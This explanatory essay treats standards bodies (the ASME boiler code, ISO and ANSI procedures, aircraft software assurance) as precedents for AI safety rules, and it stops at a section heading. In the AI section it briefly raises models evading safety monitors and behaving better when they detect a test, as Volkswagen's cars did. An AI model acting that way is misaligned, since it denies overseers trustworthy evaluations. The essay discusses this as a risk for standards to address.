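# Standards Bodies as Precedents for Industry-Written AI Safety Rules

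## What technical standards are and who writes them

A technical standard is a written specification for building, testing or managing something, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards bodies are the organisations that develop and publish these standards. Many standards cover details few people think about, such as the pitch of a screw thread, but a good deal of modern safety law, including rules for boilers, aircraft software, power grids and medical devices, began as standards that private experts wrote and governments later made compulsory. It became a practical question whether AI rules could develop the same way in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google,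 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

### Standards, laws, policies and codes of ethics

The US government's working definition is in the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the policy on how federal agencies use private standards. The broad definition covers rules for products and production methods, management practices, definitions of terms, dimensions, materials, performance, test methods and labels. It leaves out professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. The exclusion makes sense because compliance with these is harder to check. People can argue for years about whether an engineer put public safety first, as an engineering society's code of ethics may require, but anyone with a gauge can check whether a boiler's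 steel plate is as thick as the standard requires.

A law binds people whether or not they agreed to it, while a standard binds nobody until a legislature, a regulator or a customer requires it. A company policy differs from a standard because the company writes it for itself and can change it at any time. According to the magazine Farm Collector, Russell & Co., an engine builder in Massillon, Ohio, inspected its own boilers every two weeks when the state required no inspections. That was a good policy, but it did not protect people who worked near other companies' boilers.

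Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, certification or declaration that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard. It can be a supplier's own declaration or something more demanding, such as an outside inspector examining the inside of a boiler. The organisation that writes a standard is often not the one that checks compliance.

US policy also distinguishes voluntary consensus standards from other standards. The Office of Management and Budget requires the process for writing them to be open to interested parties, to be balanced so that no single interest dominates, and to include due process and a route of appeal. The process must end in consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Many useful standards don't meet these requirements, including those that a few companies write among themselves.

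### The organisations

The best-known standards body is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national bodies with one member per country. ISO does not admit individuals or companies, so a firm that wants to influence an ISO standard has to work through its national member. Some members are part of their governments or hold a government mandate, and others are private organisations. Full members vote on standards and may sell and adopt them at home, while correspondent and subscriber members have less access. The members meet each year in a General Assembly that decides strategy, a Council helps govern the organisation, and a secretariat in Geneva runs daily operations. Technical committees develop the standards and answer to a Technical Management Board. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works in a similar way for electrical and electronic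 technology.

Most American standards bodies developed around a trade or a hazard. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers boilers and many other kinds of machinery. ASTM International publishes specifications and test methods for materials. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes the National Electrical Code and fire codes. UL, which began as Underwriters Laboratories, writes product safety standards, and a sister company tests products against them. RTCA produces guidance for aviation electronics, including the document that most makers of aircraft software follow when seeking Federal Aviation Administration approval. None of these bodies can make a document binding just by publishing it.

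The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation and the US member of ISO, accredits the bodies that write standards but does not write standards itself. It examines a body's procedures for openness, balance and due process. An accredited body may then submit its documents, such as ASME's boiler code, for approval as American National Standards. ANSI reviews how a committee reached agreement and leaves the engineering to the committee, so approval is good evidence that the procedure was fair but only indirect evidence that the rule is sound. (In conformity assessment, accreditation means formal recognition that a laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent.) Committee procedures matter to government because a 1996 law directed federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, as ANSI's *Federal Government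 Activities* explains.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is easily confused with all of these because of its name. It is a government measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, with laboratories in Maryland and Colorado. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and much of its work is still the science of accurate, repeatable measurement. NIST also coordinates federal conformity assessment. When an agency chooses its own standard over an existing private one, it sends its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget through NIST. Companies do not run NIST, and it does not license products or fine their makers, so it is neither an industry body nor a regulator.

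A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its industry, often under a government regulator. The AI companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, as their model. A self-regulatory organisation can punish its members, whereas ASME can only withdraw the use of its stamp from a firm that ignores its standards.

### The ASME boiler code

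The boiler code was the first full example of a private safety standard becoming public law across the United States. Its history also shows the stages such a rule goes through. Someone chooses what the rule will specify, a committee drafts it, and a government adopts it. Inspectors then check boilers against it, and the committee revises it as the technology changes.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company recorded 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for that year and more than 2,000 for the society's first decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so at least one in 500 was exploding each year. Owners were also running boilers at higher pressures, typically 80 pounds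 per square inch in 1890, up from 30 in 1850. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, an engineer in California's boiler inspectorate, gives 300 to 400 violent explosions and 400 to 500 deaths a year for the early 1900s. The number of boilers had grown by then, so the higher count does not mean that each one had become more dangerous.

On March 20, 1905, a boiler exploded in the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed, broken gas lines fed the fire, and 58 people died. *The Grover Disaster* (Canavan, 2018) counts another 150 injured and attributes the explosion to a boiler built for three floors that was serving four. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* reports 117 injured and says an old back-up boiler was running while the newer one was under maintenance. Massachusetts responded with a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in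 1908, including a 25 psi limit for cast-iron boilers.

Ohio took longer. Its steam engineers had sought an inspection law for years, and two bills had failed in the legislature before three boilers blew up at a tin-plate mill in Canton in May 1910, killing at least fifteen men. Farm Collector also repeats a complaint that Ohio had become a dumping ground for old boilers prohibited in Indiana and other states, which sellers repainted and tarred to look sound. The legislature passed a boiler law in May 1911.

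Each new state law made life harder for manufacturers, because a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. Makers had to satisfy each set of rules and put each jurisdiction's stamp on their boilers. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes C.E. Gorton, who chaired a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws, as saying, "I had the pleasure of seeing a boiler with twenty-two stamps." Industry had already tried to agree on a specification, which Hartford drew up in 1888 and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted the following year, but it could not override a state's rules.

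In 1911 Edward Meier, ASME's president and the head of a boiler company, proposed that the society write a code. John A. Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee. Its other members included two professors, an insurance engineer, a steel producer and boiler manufacturers. Seventeen advisers, drawn from railroads, insurers, boiler users and makers of different kinds of boiler, approved the rules unanimously. Neither list includes anyone from a trade union, although workers were usually the people closest to a boiler when it burst.

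The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprinted the whole code and includes the committee's covering letter. "The primary object of these Rules is to secure safe boilers," the committee wrote, adding that it had avoided "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice". A code written on those terms can bring careless makers up to the level of careful ones, but it is less likely to require more than the careful ones already do.

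The rules themselves were concrete. Plate exposed to the fire had to be of a specified grade of steel, and the pressure allowed in a cylindrical shell followed from a formula:

P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

P is the highest working pressure allowed, TS the tensile strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate, and R the inside radius of the shell. FS is the factor of safety, the required ratio of calculated bursting pressure to working pressure. A shell with a radius of 30 inches, made of half-inch steel plate with a tensile strength of 55,000 psi and a seam 80% as strong as the plate, should burst at about 733 psi. Under the code's factor of 5 for new boilers, the owner may run it at up to about 147 psi. The method depended on engineers already understanding why boilers burst, being able to measure every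 quantity in the formula, and having a margin wide enough to cover what they could not see.

Some manufacturers objected to the code's limits on pressure, and railroad managers wanted separate inspection requirements. According to ASME, John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused the society of underhanded dealing and of trying to sabotage his company. ASME still published the code, dated 1914, in 1915 as a single small book of 114 pages.

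In California, such a book became law through the state's Industrial Accident Commission, which had legal power to issue safety orders. The commission asked two committees to draft rules for boilers, and this time unions sat alongside the manufacturers, insurers and users. One order in the draft adopted the ASME code with changes to ten paragraphs, all of them about boilers already in use. Western manufacturers feared that eastern firms would take over the market. But by Cook's account, the largest Californian maker built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the ten before, and at 30% lower cost. Wartime demand may explain part of that, since the orders took effect in January 1917.

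By 1921 at least seven states and the city of Detroit applied the ASME rules to new boilers. Massachusetts still used its own rules, which had helped to start the process. Rules for old boilers still differed from state to state. For a boiler more than twenty years old with overlapping riveted seams, a design that hid cracks from inspectors, Ohio required a factor of safety of 4.5, California 5.5 and Massachusetts 6. If the shell in the example above had been that old, its owner could have run it at 163 psi in Ohio, 133 in California and 122 in Massachusetts. Other places had no boiler law for decades. Seattle passed one in 1920 and Spokane in 1936, but Washington State didn't pass one until 1951, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Celebrate the 75th Anniversary of Boiler Law in Washington*. By the early 2000s, ASME reported that 49 states and every Canadian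 province had adopted at least some sections of the code.

Adopting the code would have had little effect without inspectors. California's draft orders required a yearly internal and external inspection of most boilers. A new boiler without the ASME stamp had to pass a joint inspection and meet a factor of safety of at least 6, so a maker who ignored the code had to accept a lower working pressure. The California Industrial Accident Commission planned to let insurance companies' inspectors do some of the inspecting if they passed the state's examination and sent in their reports within 21 days. The insurers had to report any boiler they refused to cover. In December 1919 a group of chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to set uniform qualifications, as the National Board's *Our First 100 Years* recounts. A state could then trust an inspection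 done elsewhere. By 1924 the board had commissioned 338 inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

The committee expected its rules to become outdated, so it asked ASME for a permanent committee that would meet at least once every two years and hear all interested parties. The code has grown ever since, and the 2001 edition ran to more than 16,000 pages. Legal requirements do not automatically change with the code. California adopted the 1914 edition in 1917 and kept it until 1925, when it revised its orders to adopt the 1924 edition. Illinois now applies the 2025 edition, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation of National Standards* expressly excludes any later one, so ASME's later changes will have no legal force there until the state adopts them.

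## Choosing what the rule should specify

The committee that wrote the boiler code specified steel, seams and thickness. It could instead have required every boiler to hold twice its working pressure and left the design to the maker, or written instructions for running the pressure test, checking an engineer's drawings, or training staff and recording mistakes. The modern ASME code has some of each. The maker of a pressure vessel calculates the wall thickness, usually fills the finished vessel with water at 1.3 times its rated pressure or more, employs welders who have passed a qualifying test, and keeps a written quality-control system.

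### Five kinds of requirement

A design requirement fixes features of the product, such as the grade and thickness of a plate. Before writing one, a committee needs to know why the product fails and at least one design that avoids the failure. Inspectors can easily check whether a product meets the requirement. But it disadvantages makers with a better idea, because a rule about riveted seams doesn't help someone who wants to weld. A firm can also technically comply by building just below the size at which the rule applies, or by using the right plate in a boiler with a weakness the committee never considered.

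A performance requirement sets a result and lets the maker decide how to reach it. The committee must know which result matters for safety, how much is enough, and how to measure it before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't need to know the best design. New designs can qualify, but each needs its own evidence, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. Makers who get around a performance requirement usually do so by designing for the measurement. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and switched the pollution controls fully on. The US regulator said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

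A test method describes how to take a measurement and need not set a pass mark. ASTM's methods for pulling a steel bar apart, for example, specify the bar's shape and the speed of the pull. Those writing a method have to establish that different laboratories will get the same result and that the result predicts what happens in use. This takes rounds of trials, and afterwards every firm needs the equipment or has to pay someone who has it. A fixed routine can also make cheating possible. The emissions test followed one, which made it repeatable but also allowed Volkswagen to cheat.

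When nobody can measure the result well enough, a committee can instead write a development process standard, which sets out how engineers should write requirements, review designs and test the product. The committee needs to know which practices prevent mistakes, and the evidence for that is usually weaker than the evidence about materials such as steel. Following the standard is expensive because a change to the product can mean repeating reviews and updating records. A firm can complete every step and still build the wrong product, or it can write the review records only after the work is done.

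A management system standard covers how a firm assigns responsibility, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects faults. ISO 9001 does this for quality and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. A committee can write one while knowing little about how the product fails, which makes it the easiest kind to write for a new technology. Compliance requires staff time, audits and certificates. The firm may also set itself easy goals and document that it meets them, so it can be certified for consistently making a product that doesn't work.

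### The wall of a pressure vessel

ASME's current formula for the wall of a cylindrical vessel is a design requirement with a century of testing behind it:

t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)

Thickness, pressure and inside radius have the same letters as in the 1914 formula. S is the allowable stress, the greatest pull per square inch that the code permits in that steel. It replaces the earlier formula's tensile strength divided by the factor of safety. E, the joint efficiency, now applies to a weld instead of a riveted seam.

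Most of the formula follows from balancing two forces on a one-inch-long ring of the vessel, imagined as cut in half down its length. The pressure pushes the halves apart with a force of 2RP, and the wall holds them together at two edges, each of which can safely carry tS. Setting the forces equal gives t = PR/S. Multiplying S by E allows for the weld, and the 0.6P term corrects for the inner surface of the wall carrying more stress than the outer.

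For a vessel with a pressure of 200 psi, a radius of 30 inches, an allowable stress of 20,000 psi and a joint efficiency of 0.85, the numerator is 6,000 and the denominator is 17,000 − 120, or 16,880, so the wall must be at least 0.36 inches thick. The designer then adds an allowance for corrosion and orders the next thicker standard plate.

The 20,000 psi for S comes from tests in which a laboratory clamps a machined bar of the steel and pulls until it stretches permanently and then snaps. A common vessel steel, SA-516 Grade 70, has to withstand at least 70,000 psi before it breaks, and ASME divides that by 3.5. The code also limits S to two-thirds of the stress at which the steel starts to stretch permanently, but for this steel that limit is above 20,000 psi, so the lower figure is used. For hot vessels, ASME also relies on long tests of how steel slowly stretches under load. The joint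 efficiency depends on inspection. For the best type of weld, a maker who X-rays every joint may use 1.0, and one who X-rays samples may use 0.85. With no X-rays the figure is 0.70 and the wall in the example grows to 0.43 inches, so the maker can choose between paying for inspection and paying for more steel.

Under the 1914 code's safety factor of 5, the same steel would have had an allowable stress of 14,000 psi, and the wall would have been 0.51 inches thick. ASME lowered the factor in steps as materials, welding and inspection improved, and the same vessel now needs about 30% less steel. All of this depends on stress rising predictably with pressure. In a thin wall, doubling the pressure doubles the stress, so a vessel that holds 260 psi in the water test has a margin at 200 psi.

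### Aircraft software

Software has no physical dimensions to measure. DO-178C, the 2011 edition of RTCA's guidance for aircraft software, mainly covers the development process, and the amount of work it requires depends on what would happen if the software failed.

The process starts with the aircraft system. Engineers place each possible failure in one of five categories, from catastrophic, which could mean the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths, to no effect on safety, as *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes. The category determines the software's level. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, gives the number of objectives at each level:

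| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The biggest step is between levels D and C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but one of them is a demanding form of testing. Suppose the software allows reverse thrust if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning or the aircraft is below ten feet. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program, and one landing might be enough for this rule. At level B, tests must make the decision come out both true and false, which takes at least two tests. Level A requires evidence that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four tests. The higher levels also have more objectives "with independence", which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains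 as verification by someone who did not produce the item.

*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, states that an applicant should satisfy every objective for the level and produce records that demonstrate this. The records mostly link one piece of work to another, tracing each requirement to code and to a test, and reviewers sign off each stage.

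This system works badly when the original requirement or safety assessment is wrong. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its specification allowed. Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic. Two crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. More thorough testing against the same specification would not have exposed the mistake.

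### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The target rate for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. It has to be this low because the risk adds up across a fleet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a critical system failing at that rate would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. The obvious approach would be to set a performance requirement and have the maker run the software until its failure rate is clear.

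Two NASA researchers calculated how long that would take. If each input to a program has a small, constant probability p of causing a failure, and the program receives K inputs per unit of time, then the chance of at least one failure in time t is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

A flight-control program might take ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep the chance of failure during the flight to one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input has to be about 2.8 in a million billion. The average time to a failure is then about ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, put the expected test time before one failure at 1,141,550 years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They note that test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Even one failure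 would be far too little data for a reliable estimate.

Fixing bugs during the test doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli took data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that rate of improvement continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

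Their own argument starts from the best possible test result, which is no failures at all. For an observer with no earlier reason to trust or distrust the program, the chance of surviving a further time t after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and about a one-in-a-million chance of a billion more. An observer who already had strong grounds for confidence could claim more, but that claim would rest mostly on those grounds and very little on the test.

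A boilermaker avoids this problem by testing the vessel at pressures above those it will face in use. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a programmer usually can't do the same, because software fails on particular combinations of events. Engineers have no single stress to turn up and no assurance that similar inputs will give similar results. A flight computer that copes with ten times the normal traffic may still fail on one unusual message when traffic is light.

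So DO-178C specifies the development work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason for giving no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". But a good process does not prove a failure rate of one in a billion either. Littlewood and Strigini apply similar statistics to a development method with a perfect record. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target, even assuming the next project resembles the previous ten. Process evidence can justify some confidence in level A software, but it cannot show that the aircraft system meets its required failure rate.

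Some programs are easier to test. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.32 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one useful case, and that firms may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state explicitly what they claim a system will do and under which conditions. A reviewer can then dispute those claims as well as the paperwork.

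### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sets numerical targets for each of its four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. The targets depend on whether the safety function acts only when something goes wrong, like a reactor shutdown system, or works frequently or continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
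|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The targets in the two columns require very different amounts of testing. About 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would give 95% confidence that a shutdown system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. At one a minute, that takes three weeks. For a system in continuous use, showing with the same confidence that it meets the highest failure rate allowed at level 4 takes about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years. The test also has to resemble real use, and hours logged before a software change may no longer count.

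For software, IEC 61508 relies largely on lists of recommended techniques, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. At level 4 it highly recommends testing on statistically chosen inputs, although it acknowledges elsewhere that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The numerical target is therefore closer to an aspiration for complex software in continuous use, though it is a real performance requirement for hardware that wears out.

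### What could play the part of pressure for AI

For an AI rule to work like the boiler formula, someone would have to find a quantity that all companies can measure the same way, that tracks the danger, and that has a known safe limit. The computing power used in training is easy to count, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. But better methods let developers train more capable models with less computing. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

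In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how well those probabilities match the text that follows. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

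In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's measurements and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be.

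Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, as Faisal reports from Kaplan's article. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

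Other evidence supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that on OpenAI's own graph, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download and found that scores at a given perplexity rose about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as the scores of the best such models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is not sure of, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

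Companies could also game a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model which never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to distinguish a subtler one from a legitimate change in training method. The companies' figures also aren't directly comparable, since each company measures loss on its own data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve that fairly easily by testing every model on the same texts. A harder problem is that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then make a sudden jump in capability when it loosened.

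Even a perfect measure of perplexity would supply only the P in the boiler formula. There is still no test equivalent to the tensile test to show how much capability a given set of safeguards can contain. Massachusetts could set a flat 25 psi limit on cast-iron boilers without an elaborate formula, but it had decades of boiler explosions to learn from. Altman and Brockman partly accept this difficulty, since they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Monitoring would then be the safety requirement, and perplexity would determine when a developer has to meet it.

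Kaplan's alternative measures more of the hazard directly. According to Faisal, he wants a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These would be performance requirements, and each needs a test method that different auditors can repeat. The monitoring tests could also fail as Volkswagen's emissions tests did, because a model that detects a test could behave better during it than afterwards. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify the results. Larsen and colleagues would accept even a simple perplexity limit as a start, and amend it as companies found ways around it,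 as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. Neither Pachocki nor Altman and Brockman named a third party to do this.

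## Drafting and revising a standard by consensus

After choosing the kind of requirement it wants, a committee has to agree on the wording and the numbers. Seventeen advisers approved the first boiler code unanimously, but an ISO committee can include thirty or more countries and can rarely expect unanimity. ISO and the IEC decide through a fixed series of drafts and votes. The current procedure, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), is the first single rulebook for both organisations. It took effect on October 5, 2026, according to ISO's letter to members about the changes (ISO, 2026).

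### From proposal to publication

Each national member chooses whether to participate in or observe each committee. Participating members must vote and contribute to meetings, and those that persistently fail to do so become observers. Observers receive the documents and can comment on them. Every national member can vote on the last two drafts, whatever its status in the committee.

| Stage | Document | Who decides | What it takes | Time to vote or comment |
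|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members | Two-thirds of those voting, and enough members offering experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | Consensus, without a formal vote | No fixed time |
| Committee | Committee draft | The chair, after members comment | Consensus; a two-thirds vote can settle a doubtful case | 8 to 16 weeks |
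| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national members | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft | All national members | The same two tests | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International Standard | The Geneva secretariat | No vote | Within 6 weeks |

A company cannot propose a standard directly and has to persuade a national member, another committee or a recognised partner organisation to propose it. The proposer names a project leader and supplies at least an outline of the text. Members that vote against the proposal must give a reason, or their votes don't count. At least four members must also offer experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members. Without that condition, a committee could easily approve work that nobody intended to do.

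The experts in the working group then write the draft. National members appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity rather than as delegates. They make most of the technical choices, such as the size of a safety factor. A country that first reads the draft at the enquiry stage can still object, but by then others may have spent two years on it.

The committee draft stage is the main opportunity for countries to change the content. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it circulates revised drafts until the chair judges that the participating members agree. If the experts already agree, the chair may skip this stage. An enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, members vote on a final draft or on a second enquiry draft. Nobody can make technical changes to the final draft, so ISO keeps any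 comments on it for the next revision.

At their default lengths, the votes and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. Drafting and answering comments take up most of the remaining time. ISO cancels a project that has no enquiry draft after 30 months or has not reached the approval stage after 36. A project can get one extension of up to 12 months, and time that laboratories spend comparing test results does not count. A committee may also spend up to 24 months on preliminary work before the formal proposal. A standard could therefore take more than six years to reach the final vote without missing a deadline.

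### A ballot that fails with 70% support

Suppose all 30 participating members of a committee vote on an enquiry draft, with 21 in favour and nine against. The draft has 70% approval, so it passes the two-thirds test. Four countries outside the committee also vote in favour. Nine of the 34 votes, or 26.5%, are therefore negative, so the draft fails the one-quarter test.

Very small changes would reverse the result. If one of the nine opponents had abstained, the count would be 8 out of 33, or 24.2%, and the draft would pass. The same would happen if one opponent had sent no technical comments with its vote, because ISO excludes negative votes without them. A ballot can therefore depend on whether a comment counts as technical, and disputes about that go to the technical management board. Two more approvals from outside the committee would also be enough, since 9 out of 36 is exactly a quarter.

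When only participating members vote, the one-quarter test is always harder to pass than the two-thirds test, because it requires 75% approval. The two-thirds test matters when many outside countries also vote. If 19 of 30 participating members and 20 outside countries approved a draft, and the other 11 members voted against it, only 22% of all votes would be negative, but the draft would fail because it had only 63% support inside the committee. This prevents countries that only vote from outvoting those that did the work, although countries could still pack a committee because they can become participating members at any time.

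After a failed ballot, the chair can put a revised draft to another eight-week vote, send it back to the committee for comments, or turn it into a less demanding kind of document. The committee can also cancel the project.

### What consensus means

ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The definition also requires an effort to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

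Opposition is sustained if people express it in minuted meetings and an important part of an affected interest maintains it. The committee's leaders decide what most of those words mean in a given case. If every insurer on a boiler committee refused to accept thinner walls, the chair would probably have to treat that as sustained opposition. An objection from one manufacturer with an unusual design would probably get only a note in the minutes. The leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but the standard can go ahead if they fail. Sustained opposition also stops being a consideration at the enquiry and approval ballots, where only the vote count matters.

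A participating member that thinks the committee broke the rules, or that a decision would harm trade, safety, health or the environment, has eight weeks to appeal. The appeal can go from a subcommittee to its parent committee, then to the technical management board and finally to the governing council. Appeals about the content of a draft must raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage ISO's or the IEC's reputation. Work continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote. Companies and campaign groups can appeal only through their national member.

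### ANSI's requirements

ISO counts votes by country and relies on each country to consult the affected interests at home. American standards bodies put representatives of those interests on the committee itself. The *Essential Requirements* (ANSI, 2025) sets the minimum rules for these bodies. ANSI still used that edition for this year's compliance checks (ANSI, 2026).

Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part. A standards body can't set undue financial barriers or require voters to be members of the body. It sorts voters into interest categories, starting with producers, users and a general category, and can add others such as labour, insurers or regulators. The usual test of balance is that no category holds more than a third of the committee's seats for a safety standard, or half for any other standard. A body may ask ANSI to approve a different formula. If its committee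 is unbalanced, it has to look for more members. ANSI requires a test for dominance only if someone complains in writing.

The one-third limit stops producers from passing a rule by themselves, but it still gives them something close to a veto. On a safety committee of 30, they could hold ten seats. In ANSI's example of an adequate vote, more than half the members take part and at least two-thirds of those voting approve, not counting abstentions. If all ten producers vote against a draft and the other 20 members vote for it, it passes with exactly two-thirds. If one of those 20 abstains, support falls to 19 out of 29, or 65.5%, and the draft fails.

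ANSI also gives objectors more rights than ISO does. The standards body must try to resolve each objection made in the public comment period or with a negative vote, and explain in writing what it did and why. If the objector is still dissatisfied, the body must explain how to appeal. It must also show unresolved objections to the voting members, who may then change their votes, so an outsider's argument reaches the people making the decision. Appeals are mainly about procedure, including whether a technical issue got a fair hearing, so a critic whose objection was fairly heard and rejected may have no further recourse.

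### Who pays for the experts

ISO and the IEC count four main costs: their national members' spending, the Geneva offices, travel, and the experts' time. Members' dues pay for most of the Geneva offices. Committee and working group meetings are free to attend, but ISO doesn't pay the experts' salaries, so their employers usually do.

An expert who spends one day a week on a standard for three years gives up about seven months of full-time work. A large manufacturer can treat that time as a business expense, and may earn it back if the standard suits its products. A trade union or consumer group has no products to earn it back from. Online meetings reduce travel costs but not the hours of work.

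ANSI deals with part of this by requiring members to declare any funding they receive to take part. Standards bodies also normally classify consultants by the interests they represent, so a professor who attends on behalf of a boiler manufacturer should count as a producer. These rules make it harder to hide who is paying, but they don't fund people who have no sponsor.

### Faster routes

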